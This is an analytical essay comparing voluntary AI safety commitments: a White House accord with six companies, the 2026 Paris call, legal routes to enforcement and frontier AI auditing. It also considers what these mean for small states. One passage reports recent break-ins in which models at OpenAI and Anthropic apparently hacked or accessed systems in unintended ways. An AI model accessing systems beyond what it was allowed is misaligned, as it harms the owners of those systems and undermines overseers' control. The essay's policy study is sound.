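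Outside verification has the strongest statistical support, at least where good conduct is expensive and hard to observe. Within AI, requiring reports by a set date has the clearest record, though the result has mostly been documents. The case for technical help and members-only benefits relies more on reasoning and on evidence from other fields. The San Francisco Declaration comes closest to a club that reserves benefits for its members, but even it has no procedure for withholding anything from a member.

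### The White House accord

*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal) quotes the accord that President Trump signed with the heads of six companies and confirms who they were. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also gives the number of companies as six.

Each company promises four layers of oversight. It will "implement" internal controls, "empower" a team to check that they work, have an outside auditor or evaluator assess them, and "designate" an independent committee of its board to receive the reports. The company is committing to set up organisational structures, much as an ISO 14001 certificate shows that a factory has a management system. The committee must see that the company fixes any problems, but none of the four layers sets a danger threshold or requires the company to delay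 a release until the fix is made.

One clause is much stricter, requiring controls to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A single break-in would show that a company had fallen short, however good its procedures looked. The victim may also detect the break-in, so outsiders don't depend entirely on the developer to report it. The break-ins of the previous months had shown that at least OpenAI and Anthropic could fail to keep this promise.

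The other promises are harder to check from outside. The auditors report to the board, and the accord's four layers include no deadline or duty to publish. The accord also creates no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both announce a successful audit after very different checks. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could reduce this problem.

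Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. That confidence would depend partly on the board committees, whose independence may be limited. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so directors who oppose him risk losing their seats.

OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to outside assessors, though Anthropic did so under an earlier promise. It is unclear whether the other four have appointed an auditor for this purpose or set up the board committee.

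### The Paris call

States and companies both signed the Paris call of 9 November, and the official lists of signatories still conflict. The Dutch government's list includes Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, which are missing from the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada. The Canadian list includes a Japanese company, Sakana AI, that the Dutch list omits.

A French communiqué reported by ABC Color may explain why the Dutch list has three more states than Canada's. The leaders it lists as participants, plus France's, represent the same nine states as the Dutch list. The Dutch government may therefore have listed participants as signatories, or the three extra states may have signed after Canada published its version. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* lists Japan as an endorser. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron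 of France* (2026) confirms that the British prime minister joined the call but doesn't show whether he signed.

The host's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), includes a reference to verification that Canada's page lacks, so Canada probably published an earlier draft.

Developers "commit to disclose" their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also "commit to implement" mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use, but a developer could keep that promise without ever using the mechanism. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* described a broader commitment, to shut systems down when things go awry.

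The signatories chose weaker verbs for several of the harder problems. Developers only "acknowledge" the danger of people removing a model's safeguards. Governments "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. All the signatories say they are committed to sharing information about incidents, but in the detailed passage they only recognise the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They also have no shared risk limits, as Stanciuc pointed out.

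The promise to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" sounds the strongest, but the standards are those "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so it is only as demanding as each state's standards. France already has some under European law. Sierra Leone would first have to write its own or recognise someone else's, and would then need officials able to oversee companies based abroad.

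Other duties suit a small state better. Governments "commit to offer" confidential channels for whistleblowers, which requires a few trained officials and some legal protection. Any signatory could set one up within a year, and outsiders could check whether it existed. In a country where no developer has staff, the channel would probably receive few reports about frontier models, though employees of a company or ministry that uses the models might have something to report.

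Less than a month after the signing, there was no clear sign of the public repository of evaluation results or the common reporting format, and the Paris text sets no date for either. Britain offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute on 30 November, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain also said the institute would publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami. The Paris text favours this kind of help, but Britain presented it as part of its own campaign for an agreement at the G20, whose presidency it takes over in 2027.

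| Feature | White House accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| Precise wording | Names the bodies to set up; "robust" controls have no measure | Clear on disclosure, weaker on incidents and open-weight models |
| Duties matched to capacity | All signatories are large companies | Separate duties for governments and developers |
| Dated public reporting | No public report or date in the four layers | Public results promised, without a date |
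| Outside verification | An outside auditor or evaluator for each company | Independent evaluators, "as appropriate" |
| Cost of withdrawal | None stated | None stated |
| Benefits reserved for members | None stated | None; the repository would be open to everyone |
| Technical help | Companies share good practice | Wider access to evaluation methods, without a budget |
| Route into law | "May make sense to codify" the steps | Relies on national standards; governments see a need for liability rules |

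On this comparison, the accord promises an audit more firmly, while the Paris call provides better for publishing results. Neither penalises a signatory that leaves. A British charity published the ten Dumfries House Principles on 4 December 2026, after King Charles III had brought AI companies together. These are broader still, with aims such as AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" (WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*; LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King*).

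### How a pledge becomes enforceable

A voluntary promise can gain legal force without being rewritten. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that would probably mislead a reasonable customer about something important to their decision. A company doesn't have to promise an outside audit, but it may have broken the law if it advertises one that never took place.

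The FTC has used this power with other voluntary schemes. It brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to belong to Privacy Shield, an arrangement for protecting personal data sent from Europe to the United States. For a first deception, the FTC usually seeks an order to stop, and it can ask for fines if the company violates that order. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of an earlier privacy order.

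How well this works for AI pledges depends on their wording. A court can establish whether an auditor examined a model before release, but it would be difficult to prove that a company's controls weren't "robust". Lawyers may therefore advise a company to promise less or only in general terms. The commission must also be willing to bring the case, which is less certain when the president sponsored the pledge. State attorneys general can bring cases under similar state laws.

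In the European Union, legislation came before the voluntary code of practice. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the code describes one way to do so. A developer that declines to sign, as Meta did, must still meet the legal requirements by other means. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of these models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing therefore affects how a company shows that it complies more than what it has to achieve.

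California now requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, a practice that companies had begun voluntarily. The law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using very large amounts of computing power. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks. New York has passed a similar law. Selection matters less under such laws because a large developer cannot avoid them by declining to sign.

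But the companies still write the frameworks, so a penalty for breaking one also gives them a reason to write it loosely. A developer that promises to pause at a defined threshold risks a fine that a rival can avoid by saying it "may consider" pausing. Legislators could prevent this by specifying what a framework must at least contain or by requiring an independent party to judge it. A California bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, and the law that passed the next year left that requirement out.

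### What this does for states without developers

States that host no developer benefit from these laws unevenly. European rules cover models sold in the EU wherever the company is based, and developers don't want to lose that market, so Malta gets some protection as a member. Sierra Leone has no comparable market. Its government can read the frameworks that California requires, and its citizens may benefit if a company uses the same safeguards everywhere. But companies report serious incidents to authorities in California and Brussels, and neither law gives Sierra Leone's government a right to see the reports.

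American consumer law extends a little further, since the FTC can act on deception that harms people abroad if important parts of the conduct took place in the United States. A ministry in Sierra Leone could therefore complain to the FTC about a company's false safety claims, but it could not make the agency take up the case.

A small state can still rely on checks done by others. It could refuse to buy an AI system for its hospitals unless the seller supplied a recent audit report, or accept only models that met another regulator's requirements. Many countries similarly rely on larger regulators' assessments when they approve medicines. Reading an audit report takes much less expertise than testing a model, but the government would need to know whether the audit covered the version it was buying and the languages its patients speak.

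Publication is therefore more valuable to weak states than to strong ones. The United States can ask a developer for confidential information and may get it. A government with two technical staff and little to offer in return mostly has to rely on public information. The Paris repository, if it appears, would help such states more than the White House accord's reports to company boards.

### What a serious audit would require

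All of this depends on someone being able to check. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and a large group of colleagues published a proposal called *Frontier AI Auditing*. In an audit, as they define it, outsiders with secure access to non-public information rigorously check whether a company's safety and security claims are true and whether its practices meet relevant standards. They argue that public reports alone can't do this because much of the relevant detail is legitimately confidential and takes expertise to interpret.

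The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify, from AI Assurance Level 1 to Level 4. At Level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, while at Level 4 they check continuously and use methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Rival states would want that kind of assurance before relying on each other's promises.

Testing a finished model can show that it refuses dangerous requests, but not how the company stores the model's weights or what happens when a researcher raises a safety concern. Auditors therefore need access to staff, records and security arrangements as well as models. They also need to return, because a company can change a model or its safeguards soon after an audit ends.

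These levels show how much the White House accord leaves open. A company could hire a firm to review its documents for two weeks and say that it had met its commitment. The METR team inside Anthropic has a much stronger position, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement.

Skilled auditors are also scarce. If all six companies admitted teams the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people who could judge frontier models and had no conflict of interest. Safety institutes and developers are trying to hire the same people. A poor state is unlikely to hire them, so how well it is protected will depend on auditors whom others choose and pay.

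### The objection that pledges have no teeth

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the Paris call lacked regulators to follow it up and that such voluntary arrangements had not worked before. He said he had no objection to the call's content.

The early years of Responsible Care support his view, but the 33/50 program and the Seoul deadline seem to have changed some conduct without enforcement. Binding rules can also fail, as the health regulations did.

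Martin-Bariteau complains about both a lack of penalties and a lack of people to follow up. For a state like Sierra Leone, the lack of people is the more urgent problem.

Defenders of pledges can reply that voluntary commitments make it easier to legislate later. A pledge lets companies and officials try out a rule and gives legislators a text that the industry has already accepted. California's framework requirement developed in roughly this way. The White House accord mentions the possibility of writing its four steps into law.

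Critics fear that a pledge will be used as a reason not to legislate. The Western Journal presented the accord as an attempt to avoid "the heavy hand of regulation". King concluded from other industries that voluntary programmes work mainly when companies fear regulation. If that also holds for AI, companies have less reason to keep a pledge offered in place of a law than one offered while a law is on its way.

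### The objection that pledges favour large companies

Auditors, internal oversight teams and board committees cost a small company almost as much as they cost a large one. If they cost $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on them, and one with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. If customers or governments came to expect these arrangements, the smaller company might leave the market or sell itself to a larger rival.

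Established companies may also write the rules. Under the accord, the six signatories will meet to set standards and best practices, and legislators might later make those standards compulsory. A start-up or a foreign developer would then have to copy an organisational structure designed for companies the size of Google. The signatories need not intend this, because people naturally recommend the procedures they already use.

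A common reply is that duties can grow with size and risk. California, for example, exempts smaller companies from its most demanding requirements. An audit also adds relatively little to the cost of training a frontier model. Some small companies evidently see an advantage in joining, since Cohere, Synthesia and Black Forest Labs signed in Paris while Google and Meta did not. A trusted audit may help an unfamiliar company more than a famous one, because customers have less reason to believe the unfamiliar company's claims without it.

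This answers much of the objection to the Paris call but less of the objection to the accord, because the accord's signatories are all large and will set its standards among themselves. Publishing drafts and letting smaller developers comment would help. There is little evidence on whether AI pledges have increased the leaders' market share.

Exempting small companies also carries a risk, because a company with modest revenue can have a dangerous model. In states without developers, many businesses and ministries depend on cheap open-weight models. These states lose if audit costs drive out the suppliers, and they also lose if an exempt supplier releases a model that nobody has checked. An audit paid for by a public fund and open to small developers would ease this conflict, but neither the accord nor the Paris call provides one.
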